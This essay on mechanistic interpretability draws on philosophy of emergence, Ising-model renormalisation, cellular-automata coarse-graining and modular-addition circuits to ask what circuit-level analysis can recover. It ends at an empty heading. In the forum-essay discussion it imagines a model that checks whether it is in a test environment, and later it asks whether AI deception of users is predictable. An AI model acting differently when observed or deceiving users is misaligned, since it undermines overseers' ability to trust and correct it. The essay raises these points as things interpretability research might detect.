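# Global structure in neural networks and the limits of circuit-level explanation

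## What circuit analysis claims, and what it could miss

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts millions or billions of these weights automatically, so the people who build a network know how they trained it but not what procedure the training produced. In circuit analysis, researchers try to recover that procedure by finding the network's parts, measuring what each contributes to some behaviour, and combining the contributions into an explanation.

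*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test them. The worry is that some of the network's structure belongs to the network as a whole and goes missing when researchers take it apart. Whether that can happen depends on what a part's "contribution" is and what "missing" means, and people use both words in several senses.

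### Neurons, features and circuits

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually study. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the three founding claims of the circuits programme, which they labelled speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of its neurons) that stands for something recognisable. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that each carry out a computation. The third is that similar features and circuits appear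 in different models trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues' best-developed example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation, together covering the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. The researchers could also interpret the weights. A curve detector has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of the same orientation, arranged along the curve. They then used their description to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This tested whether they could rebuild the whole from their account of the parts, which is the step in doubt here. The test was a partial success, because the original also has many smaller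 weights whose role they did not understand.

One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to interpret, because if two neurons with five meanings each share a connection, a single weight stands for 25 connections between meanings. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate a vector of activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are candidate features and z is mostly zeros. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these features are much easier to interpret than single neurons, though many others may play no causal role in the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train language models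 with most weights held at zero, which leaves each neuron only a few connections to trace.

### Where the contributions add up exactly

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, and every layer adds to it. An attention head computes a weight for each position in the text and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time and also adds its output to the stream. No component overwrites the stream, so the final vector x is the sum of the embedding e, the outputs aᵢ of all the heads and the outputs mₗ of all the MLPs. Barez and colleagues credit this view of the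 transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

To choose the next token, the model rescales x, a step called the final normalisation, and compares the result with one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison yields a score, the logit; a higher logit means a higher probability. For a token y the arithmetic is

logit(y) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

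where w is the output vector for y, with the normalisation's learned gains folded in, and ρ is the root mean square of the entries of x. Each term, divided by ρ, is one component's direct contribution. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for the margin between two candidate labels and applies it to models that pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model fourteen heads carried half of the direct swing in that margin, but reaching 80% took 46; in SmolLM3 the figures were eight and 45. Even where the sum is exact, it can have a long tail.

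The formula doesn't fully separate the components' contributions, because ρ depends on all of them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) takes the standard approach of fixing ρ at its value from the model's run, and calls the result an approximation. This can misstate a component's effect. Suppose the stream contains only a vector u, and a late component adds a second copy of u. With ρ fixed, the formula gives that component half the credit for the logit, but removing it would halve both the numerator and ρ and leave the logit unchanged.

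*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of video classifiers, measured how much this matters in practice. The logit depends on the stream's direction but not its length, so it is insensitive to part of the output vector, and that part made up between 32% and 44% of the vector. The contributions are also too large for a single local correction at the end. The network's median block displaced the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. The additive formula exactly describes a sum that has already been computed, but it only approximates what would happen if one term were absent, and it leaves out a much larger effect than the change in ρ.

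### Where they do not

Each component takes its input from the residual stream, which earlier components have added to, so removing an early head may change the output of every later head and MLP. Researchers test for this by ablation. They replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, run the rest of the network, and compare the new output with the old one.

Suppose head A, early in the network, copies a name into the residual stream at the last position, and head B, several layers later, adds 3 to the logit of whatever name is there. The direct contributions are 0 for A and 3 for B, which correctly sum to 3. But ablating either head removes all 3 units, so the ablation effects sum to 6, twice the logit there was to explain. Both sets of figures are correct. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* keeps both kinds of account, one that credits the last component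 to add an amount to the logit and one that traces the amount back to its source.

The interaction term measures the discrepancy. Let v be any score for the behaviour, for instance 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 if it does not. For two components A and B the interaction term is

v(all) − v(without A) − v(without B) + v(without both)

which equals the sum of the two single ablation effects minus the effect of ablating both. If it is zero, the pair is additive.

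| Relation between A and B | v(all) | without A | without B | without both | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant: either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Jointly necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

With redundant parts the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing either component alone has no effect, so a researcher who ablates one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the behaviour disappears when both are removed. With jointly necessary parts the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Each ablation destroys the whole behaviour, so the single effects add up to 2, twice the total effect, and can't be read as shares of it. In language models, self-repair further complicates ablation, because later components change their output to compensate for an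 ablated one. Joint necessity is related to synergy in information theory, which is information that several sources carry together and none carries alone.

Measuring every pair can also miss components that matter. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so the interaction term of every pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Only ablating all three reveals that they do anything. A modest transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ subsets, so testing every subset is infeasible. Researchers therefore have to guess which groups to test, using something other than the ablation scores of single components.

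### Wimsatt's tests for a mere aggregate

Philosophers discussed this problem long before neural networks existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* cites John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that the influences of the elements in living things don't combine in a simple, linear way. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, makes the idea more precise by listing four conditions that a system's property must meet, relative to a given division into parts, to count as a mere aggregate of the parts' properties.

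The property must stay the same when the parts are rearranged or exchanged for equivalent ones. A logit meets this condition if we consider only the finished sum, because the order of addition makes no difference. The network that produced the terms does not meet it, because swapping a head in the second layer with one in the ninth would give each inputs unlike any it received in training. Two neurons in the same layer can be swapped without changing the network's output only if each keeps all its connections, which amounts to relabelling them.

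Adding or removing parts must change only the amount of the property. This condition holds when all other outputs are frozen, because removing one head then just lowers the logit by that head's term. It fails in the running network, where removing one half of a two-step relay like the one above eliminates the behaviour instead of weakening it.

Next, the property must stay the same when the system is taken apart and its pieces are regrouped. Summing the attention head outputs layer by layer gives the same vector as summing them all at once. But if taking the system apart means running the pieces separately, the condition fails, because a late layer has no input without the earlier ones. Sparse autoencoder features also fail the condition, because the activation reconstructed from them only approximates the original.

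Wimsatt's last condition is that the parts must not cooperate or inhibit one another in producing the property. His example of a failure is haemoglobin, whose four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart. The interaction term is a way of measuring this condition for a pair of network components. Inhibition in Wimsatt's sense requires that one component change what another adds, so a negative contribution is not enough. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the final MLPs push towards whichever label appeared most often and so work against a switch to the other one, but their contribution is still a term added to the rest.

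Whether a system counts as an aggregate also depends on the scale of measurement. Wimsatt counts a chain of ideal amplifiers as an aggregate even though their gains multiply, because the gains add on a logarithmic scale. If two amplifiers have gains of 2 and 3, and ablating one means bypassing it, the interaction term is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 for the total gain and zero for its logarithm. A researcher who scores a language model by probability may therefore find an interaction that vanishes in logits, or the reverse, in the same network. The amplifiers are also an aggregate only while they stay in series and within their linear range. Wimsatt thinks most apparent aggregates owe their simplicity to such "uninspected assumed constancies". The frozen ρ in the logit formula is also an assumed constancy, though people who use the formula usually state it.

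By these standards hardly anything is a mere aggregate, and mass is the only true case in Wimsatt's own list of examples. He calls the failure of one or more conditions emergence, and Wimsatt (1997) had already argued in *Aggregativity* that emergence in this sense is compatible with explaining a system through its parts. For example, a coil, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate on their own, but they do when wired correctly with a voltage source, and textbook theory derives the frequency from the parts and their arrangement. Circuit analysis at its best gives explanations of this kind, which do not require a network to be a mere aggregate.

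A harder problem is choosing the parts. Wimsatt, following the biologist Richard Levins, contrasts composed systems, such as an engineer's circuit, whose parts can be fully specified in isolation, with evolved systems, whose parts developed together and may not be clearly separable. Trained networks look closer to the evolved kind. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, partly because attention heads are polysemantic too. All four conditions depend on how the network is divided into parts, so an interaction between two heads might disappear under a better division. Nobody has a general method for finding such a division.

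### Three meanings of "cannot recover"

When people say that circuit analysis cannot recover some structure, they may mean only that the separately measured contributions of the parts do not sum to their combined effect. This is common, and the interaction term detects the simpler cases. The problem lies in one way of combining measurements, and an account that includes how the parts affect one another can often fix it.

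The complaint may also mean that the structure follows from a full description of the parts and their connections, but that researchers can see it only by looking at many of them together. *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, an essay on neuroscience, describes a similar problem. If a set of brain regions jointly carries out fear extinction, the unlearning of a link between, say, a light and a shock, researchers could study every region in isolation and still not discover what the set does. The problem is easier with a neural network because its builders have a record of every connection, but they may lack a reason to look at the right thousand weights at once, or a variable that summarises them. Philosophers call a property weakly emergent when the parts determine it but it is very hard to predict without simulating them.

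Or the complaint may mean that the parts do not determine the structure at all, which is strong emergence. We can rule this out for an artificial network. Each layer's activations are a function of the weights and the previous layer's activations, or the input in the case of the first layer, so the weights and input determine the entire run. Any property defined on that run, however many components it spans, is therefore the same in every exact copy of the network given the same input. A strongly emergent property would have to differ between two such copies. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, but the random numbers then count as part of the input, as does the way the hardware rounds numbers. Some facts about a network concern its relation to its surroundings. For example, whether a feature represents dogs depends in part on dogs. A description of the whole network would omit these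 facts, just as a description of its neurons would.

Someone who examines every part of a network one at a time can still miss a pattern that spans many parts, as an example from image classifiers shows. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, plotted the weights that lead into the last convolutional layer of several classifiers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The researchers compressed each neuron's incoming weights to three factors and displayed these as colours. In InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the plots showed horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron across the layer. No individual weight was unusual, but the stripes were so uniform that the researchers first took them for a bug.

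To explain the bands, Petrov and colleagues trained new networks. A simplified classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs reliably developed them. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the bands came out vertical, so the pattern reflects something about up and down in photographs and is not a numerical accident. The bands disappeared when they removed global average pooling, a step near the end of the network that averages each feature over all positions and so discards where in the image it occurred. AlexNet, an older classifier without that step, also has no bands. Petrov and colleagues infer that banding is a learned way of preserving vertical position before pooling discards it.

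The evidence for the role of pooling is good but incomplete. When the researchers pooled along the horizontal axis only, they were surprised to find that the bands disappeared from the last layer and appeared in the one before it. Retraining the three standard networks confirmed both effects, except that VGG19 kept its horizontal bands after the pooling step was removed, though it did respond to rotation. A trained network's weights completely determine its bands, but to learn why the bands were there, the researchers had to change the photographs and the architecture and train again.

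## Magnets and cellular automata, where local rules produce large-scale order

Physicists have studied order that the parts determine but no single part displays for about a century. Their standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a grid holds a spin s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The probability of any arrangement of the whole grid is proportional to

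exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. A pair adds K to the sum when its spins agree and subtracts K when they disagree, so arrangements with more agreement are more probable. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, which means that cooling the magnet raises K.

The formula has no term connecting distant spins, but the behaviour of a large square grid changes abruptly at K = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.44. Below that value, half the spins point up and half down, in patches of limited size. Above it, most spins across the whole grid point the same way. The exact solution, which Lars Onsager and C. N. Yang worked out in the 1940s and early 1950s, puts the share of spins pointing in the more common direction at 50% for K = 0.43, 87% for K = 0.45 and 96% for K = 0.5. The magnetisation, the average of all the spins, is a macro-variable that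 summarises the whole grid. It is an exact sum of the spins' values divided by the number of spins, much as a logit is an exact sum of component outputs. Neither sum explains why its terms have the values they do.

Spins in a single row do not order this way at any temperature above absolute zero. Reversing every spin to the right of some point creates only one disagreeing pair, however many spins it reverses, and a long row has many such points. On a square grid, reversing a patch creates disagreement all along its edge, so large reversed patches are improbable once K is big enough. The order therefore fails Wimsatt's rearrangement test, because the same spins under the same pairwise rule lose it when arranged in a row.

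### Summing out every second spin

Renormalisation is a way of calculating how such a system behaves at larger and larger scales. In one dimension a single step is short enough to do by hand. Take three consecutive spins a, b and c. The middle one enters the probability through the factor exp(Kab + Kbc). Adding this up over the two possible values of b gives

exp(K(a + c)) + exp(−K(a + c))

which is 2 cosh 2K if a and c agree and 2 if they disagree. With only two cases to match, we can write the result as a constant times exp(K′ac), which has the form of a direct interaction between a and c. The ratio of the two cases fixes the new coupling: exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, or equivalently

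tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Doing this to every second spin leaves a row with half as many spins, the same kind of rule and a weaker coupling. If K = 1, then tanh K is 0.76, its square is 0.58, and K′ is about 0.66. The next three steps reduce the coupling to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After four steps, the surviving spins are 16 sites apart in the original row and almost independent of each other, which is why a row has no large-scale order.

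The step keeps every statistical relation among the surviving spins. In a row, tanh K is the correlation between neighbours and (tanh K)² is the correlation between spins two apart, which the formula turns into the correlation between new neighbours. The step discards the value of each removed spin. At K = 1, if a and c are both up, there is a 98% probability that b was up; if one is up and the other down, b was equally likely to be up or down. This loss doesn't affect predictions about the surviving spins, because K′ already includes b's entire effect on them.

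Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe a renormalisation step as coarse-graining, then rescaling the variables and couplings so that the new description still gives the right large-scale measurements. Repeating the step shows how each quantity changes with scale. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. On the square grid, the distance of K from its threshold is relevant, because a K slightly above 0.44 moves further above it with each step. A weak magnetic field is relevant too, because a block of aligned spins responds to it as one large spin. Details such as the exact shape of the grid change the threshold but not how the magnetisation grows just above it. Many different materials therefore behave alike near their thresholds, which physicists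 call universality.

Summing out spins gives a more complicated result in two dimensions. If we remove alternate spins in a checkerboard pattern, each removed spin has four neighbours, which can all agree, split three to one or split two to two. A single pair coupling cannot match all three cases. The exact result needs a coupling between new neighbours, a coupling between spins on a diagonal and a coupling among four spins. Starting from K = 0.44, these are about 0.27, 0.14 and −0.04. The original rule has only pairwise interactions, but an exact coarse description of it contains a four-way interaction that cannot be found by studying pairs alone. Further steps produce more couplings over longer distances. Greenspan and colleagues use this case to warn that dropping the long-range terms by hand makes the description simple again but no longer exact.

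### Gliders, real patterns and irreducibility

Unlike magnets, whose spins fluctuate at random, cellular automata produce large-scale patterns without any randomness. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, in discrete steps, by one local rule. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, passes through three other shapes and then reappears one cell further along a diagonal. It crosses the grid by repeating this cycle, although the cells stay in place and the rule determines only whether each one is live or dead.

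The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life to explain what he called real patterns. He considered a pattern real if it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell, and the description still supports predictions. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the full list takes a million bits. A lone glider takes 24, of which 20 give its position and four give its shape and orientation. Those 24 bits are enough to predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further along its diagonal. If the glider hits something, the prediction fails and the observer has to go back to the cells or consult a catalogue of collisions. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) defines emergence in a similar way, as the existence of a many-to-one map from a detailed description to a coarser one that remains predictive after most of the detail has gone.

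The philosopher Mark Bedau called a property weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. The R-pentomino, another group of five live cells in Life, is a good example. It grows into a disordered cloud, releases six gliders, and settles into still and blinking shapes after 1,103 steps. Nobody knows how to get those numbers except by running the rule. But once someone has recognised a lone glider, they can calculate its future position without simulation, so Life has some properties that meet Bedau's condition and others that don't.

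*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, describes Stephen Wolfram's related idea of computational irreducibility. To find the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, one must run it for a million steps or do an equally large computation. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible, and that such systems are common in nature. Israeli and Goldenfeld find the definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. They therefore rely on universality, which is more firmly defined. A universal automaton, such as Life, can carry out any computation if given the right starting pattern. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern of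 a universal automaton, whether the pattern eventually dies out.

### The argument from irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, draws a pessimistic conclusion from this for neural networks. Ecologists have described ecosystems as irreducible because it is hard to specify in advance which features of a niche will matter, the communities are complex, and they can produce states that have not occurred before. The essay argues that all three will probably be true of a very capable AI acting in the world. If so, the most efficient way to predict the AI's behaviour is to run it in the exact environment in question, rather than to study its internals. The essay compares circuit-level work on large models to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards, which it considers a failure.

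The essay concedes that a detailed causal account might be possible given enough time and computation, and that coarse-grained models can make reliable but narrow predictions about irreducible systems. Its example is Fisher's principle, which predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have equal numbers of male and female offspring. This prediction is precise, but it covers only one trait of many. The essay therefore recommends safety measures that rest on simple models, such as restricting the actions available to an AI.

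Erik, the first commenter on the essay, objected that researchers want detailed knowledge of a network partly to make coarse predictions. Someone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero searches and evaluates positions can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Likewise, someone who found that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment would learn something important about its behaviour without predicting any particular output. The essay's author replied that detailed prediction was still out of reach, and sounded only somewhat less pessimistic about coarse information.

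Erik's objection seems right, and the argument has another problem. Irreducibility limits what people can predict without running the system. Much of circuit analysis explains a run that has already happened, for which the researcher has every intermediate value, and a language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. The ecologists quoted in the essay acknowledge that one can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Irreducibility is a more serious obstacle for a safety researcher who wants to know what a model will do over months in situations that nobody has tried. Whether the researcher can predict this depends on whether the question has a coarse answer.

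### Coarse-graining 256 automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often coarse answers exist in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and the longer 2006 paper. They used Wolfram's elementary automata, each a row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

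To coarse-grain a rule A, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a map P that replaces each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a new rule B on the symbols such that, for every starting row a,

P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a))

The left side runs the original rule for N steps and then coarse-grains. The right side coarse-grains first and then runs the new rule once. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the two results to be exactly equal, so the two operations must commute. The condition fails whenever two rows have the same coarse description now but different ones N steps later, because B would then have to produce two different results from the same coarse row. They excluded maps that discard no information (reversible maps) or all of it (constant maps).

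Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. These include rules from all four of Wolfram's complexity classes and rule 110, the only elementary rule proven to be universal. The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected that they failed on these only because they ran out of computing power.

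The number 240 says little about how informative the coarse descriptions are, and they vary a great deal.

| Original automaton | Block size | Coarse description | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, which looks random | 3 | Rule 128 | How large black regions decay |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | A rule with three symbols | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| Rule 110, universal | 6 | A rule with 63 symbols in place of 64 | Almost everything the original does |
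| Rule 110, universal | 5 | Rule 0, which turns every cell white | That one block never reappears |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | 2 | A four-symbol rule that copies each cell | Three kinds of persistent structure |

Rule 146 shows that a simple, exact coarse description can leave out nearly everything. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and has exactly one black neighbour. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, so runs of three or more black cells lose a cell at each end at every step, and new ones never form. If P maps a block of three to black only when all three cells are black, the coarse system follows rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. In a row that starts at random, a given block is entirely black with probability 1/8 at the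 start, 1/512 after three steps and 1/32,768 after six. The coarse picture soon turns almost completely white, while the original row continues to produce patterns that look random.

The same example shows that a coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. Some differences between blocks die out after a few steps, so merging those blocks loses nothing that affects the long run. In the reduction of rule 146 to rule 128, though, P merges blocks whose differences can spread through the row without limit. The coarse description remains valid because P maps both futures to the same symbols. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this second kind of detail relevant, meaning relevant to the original dynamics. A complex rule can become a simple one only if the coarse-graining discards such detail.

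The results for rule 110 are weaker than they first sound. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks. With blocks of twelve, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 states, about 28%, which saves computation but leaves a complicated automaton. The reduction to rule 0 works because rule 110 never produces the block white, black, white, black, white. If P maps that block to 1 and every other block to 0, every cell is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this result predictable, but qualify it with "however trivial". *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) omits the qualification and reports that rule 110 became a "much simpler predictable system".

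Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, explain that reductions to rule 0 are so easy to find because one exists whenever there is some block that the original rule cannot produce. Their algorithm abandons a partly specified P as soon as it violates the commuting condition, which let them search all reductions from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld's complete search had stopped at four. Song and Grochow found 56 new reductions, and for a dozen families of rules, including rule 110's, the new reductions led to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart. They still found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so it remains open whether those 16 have one.

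A better example of a universal system with an informative coarse description is Albert and Culik's automaton, which has 14 states per cell. Its coarse version tracks only three types of structure that persist in the original. The automaton's design made this easier, because it leaves part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to copy the cell. They also give a simpler argument that such cases must exist. Let each cell carry a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, with no interaction between the two. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

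These results show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but they do not guarantee that it is predictable in any particular one. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly subjective and partly dictated by the system, because the rule determines which maps satisfy the condition and the observer can choose only among those. For example, rule 128 would not help someone who wanted to know about small black regions in rule 146. Similarly, whether an AI system will deceive its users might be predictable from a coarse description, or it might depend on details that every workable summary discards.

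### What carries over to neural networks

Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules using blocks of two cells. When they generated four-colour automata of the same format with random rule tables, the condition for coarse-graining held for about one in 16 million. They think the difference arises because the table for a block of cells, though very large, follows entirely from one short rule applied everywhere. This regularity makes simple large-scale behaviour likely.

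Trained networks lack this advantage, because training adjusts every weight individually. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which many simple, similar parts produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb their structure from a complex environment. Magnets belong to the first kind, and brains, economies and language models to the second. A knowledge-in system can still have coarse-grained properties that allow prediction without the details, but Krakauer and colleagues see no reason to assume that it does. Researchers have to describe both the coarse property and the mechanism that produces it.

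The commuting condition does carry over to neural networks. Suppose P summarises the activations of one layer in a few variables. P is a good summary if applying some simple rule to those variables gives the same answer as running the next layers and then summarising. Causal abstraction also requires the two answers to agree when a researcher intervenes on the network. *Software in the natural world* (2024) develops a more general version of the condition, called computational closure, which also covers random processes. A network with billions of weights can't be expected to give exact agreement, so *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures how far a summary falls short. Several summaries may do equally well, and researchers have proposed ways to rank them, including a measure called effective information.

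Greenspan and colleagues want to build on renormalisation more directly. Under their research agenda, *scale-aware interpretability*, researchers who propose a scheme must answer three questions. The first is how to coarse-grain, which means choosing a notion of scale and a measure of each feature's relevance. The second is what description results, including which features remain and which the researcher can treat as small fluctuations. The third is why the description matters for interpretability, that is, which measurements bear on safety and when fine detail cannot affect them.

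Greenspan and colleagues distinguish coarse-graining that a network does from coarse-graining that researchers do to it. In implicit renormalisation, the network organises information by scale, during training or in use. Their main example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages and settles the overall composition before the textures and edges. In explicit renormalisation, researchers analyse the network with a tool whose resolution they can adjust. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, which a larger dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A good tool would have a resolution that matches the scales the network has learned, but they doubt that dictionary size alone provides this.

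The analogy with magnets is weakest in its notion of distance. In a magnet it is obvious which spins are close together, so a physicist can group neighbours into blocks. In a network, as Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge, what counts as nearby depends on the context. It could mean adjacent pixels or tokens, related items in the training data, or inputs that the network represents in similar ways. If researchers choose a measure of distance that does not match how the network's parts affect one another, they may get complicated long-range interactions, as physicists do when they sum out spins on a square grid. Greenspan and colleagues expect a "rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence", and do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense of field theory.

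Greenspan and colleagues hope the analogy will yield a guarantee called separation of scales. If the coarse features are held fixed, disturbing anything the description ignores should change a chosen measurement by no more than some small amount ε. They argue that current tools cannot bound the effect of whatever those tools leave out. Researchers could test for such a bound by perturbing the directions in which activations vary least. A failed test might mean that they had chosen the wrong scale or cutoff, or it might reveal what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues also propose building a toy model of renormalisation in networks and a general tool to succeed sparse autoencoders, but they only sketch these. So far there is little evidence that large language models have the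 properties they propose to look for.

Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the co-authors, goes further in an informal post, *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*. Some disordered materials have a property called screening, which lets a physicist study the behaviour around one spin by replacing all the distant spins with a simple background field that summarises them. Vaintrob speculates that networks might have a similar property. If so, a model's completion of a sentence would reduce to several local circuits at a few different scales, plus a summary of everything else. The extreme case is a mean-field theory, in which each part responds only to the average of the others. He warns that this is not his area and says he does not believe the model he describes. He offers it to show that very complex systems can have provable simplifications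 of this kind.

If he is right, circuit analysis would remain useful, but a complete description of a circuit would have to include its background. In the Ising model, how much the background matters depends on how quickly correlations fall with distance. In a row with K = 1, the correlation between spins 20 sites apart is about 0.004, so distant spins hardly matter. On a square grid exactly at the threshold, correlations fall only with the fourth root of distance, so making the distance 10,000 times greater reduces them by a factor of just ten, and no neighbourhood of moderate size is independent of the rest. Whether a trained network is more like the row or the grid at its threshold is an empirical question, and answering it first requires a definition of distance in a network.

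In research on language models, "emergence" often means a sudden improvement with size. In one well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the word should apply only when a network performs a task successfully and has also formed new coarse-grained internal representations that account for the success. They list five kinds of evidence, at least some of which should be present: reorganisation as the system grows, an abrupt transition, compressed representations that the model exploits, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task in another.

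This dispute is partly about terminology, but it leads to a test. Each spin in an Ising magnet interacts only with its neighbours, so nothing in the magnet responds to the magnetisation, which a physicist computes from all the spins. In a neural network, a later layer can take a weighted sum over thousands of neurons as its input, so a macro-variable can be part of the mechanism. Researchers can test whether it is by changing the proposed variable while disturbing the other activations as little as possible, then checking whether the output changes as the coarse description predicts.

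## Modular addition, an algorithm spread over a population of neurons

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and taking the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 59, for instance, 40 and 30 give 11. Small networks learn to do this perfectly, and researchers can describe what nearly every neuron in them does, but the answer can be read only from the neurons' combined output.

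A network trained on only some of the pairs often memorises them first. Thousands of training steps later it abruptly starts to get the unseen pairs right, a change that researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had gone through it and found that they used trigonometry. The transformers placed each number x on a circle at the angle ωx, where ω = 2πf/p. The whole number f is the frequency, which is how many times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. Each candidate answer c gets a logit proportional to

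cos(ω(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With p = 59 and f = 12, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer five places away scores 0.994. The networks therefore combine several frequencies, which give high scores to different wrong answers. If frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.9.

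Nanda and colleagues described what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, filled this gap for a simplified transformer with p = 59 and 512 neurons, which gets all 3,481 pairs right. Its attention weights are constant, so the MLP receives the average of the two points on the circle. The average of cos ωa and cos ωb is

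cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2)

and the same holds for the sines. The averaged point therefore lies at half the angle the network needs, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, who discovered this variant in 2023, named it the pizza algorithm, and named the original the clock algorithm. In the pizza version, the MLP's job is to double the angle.

### What one neuron adds

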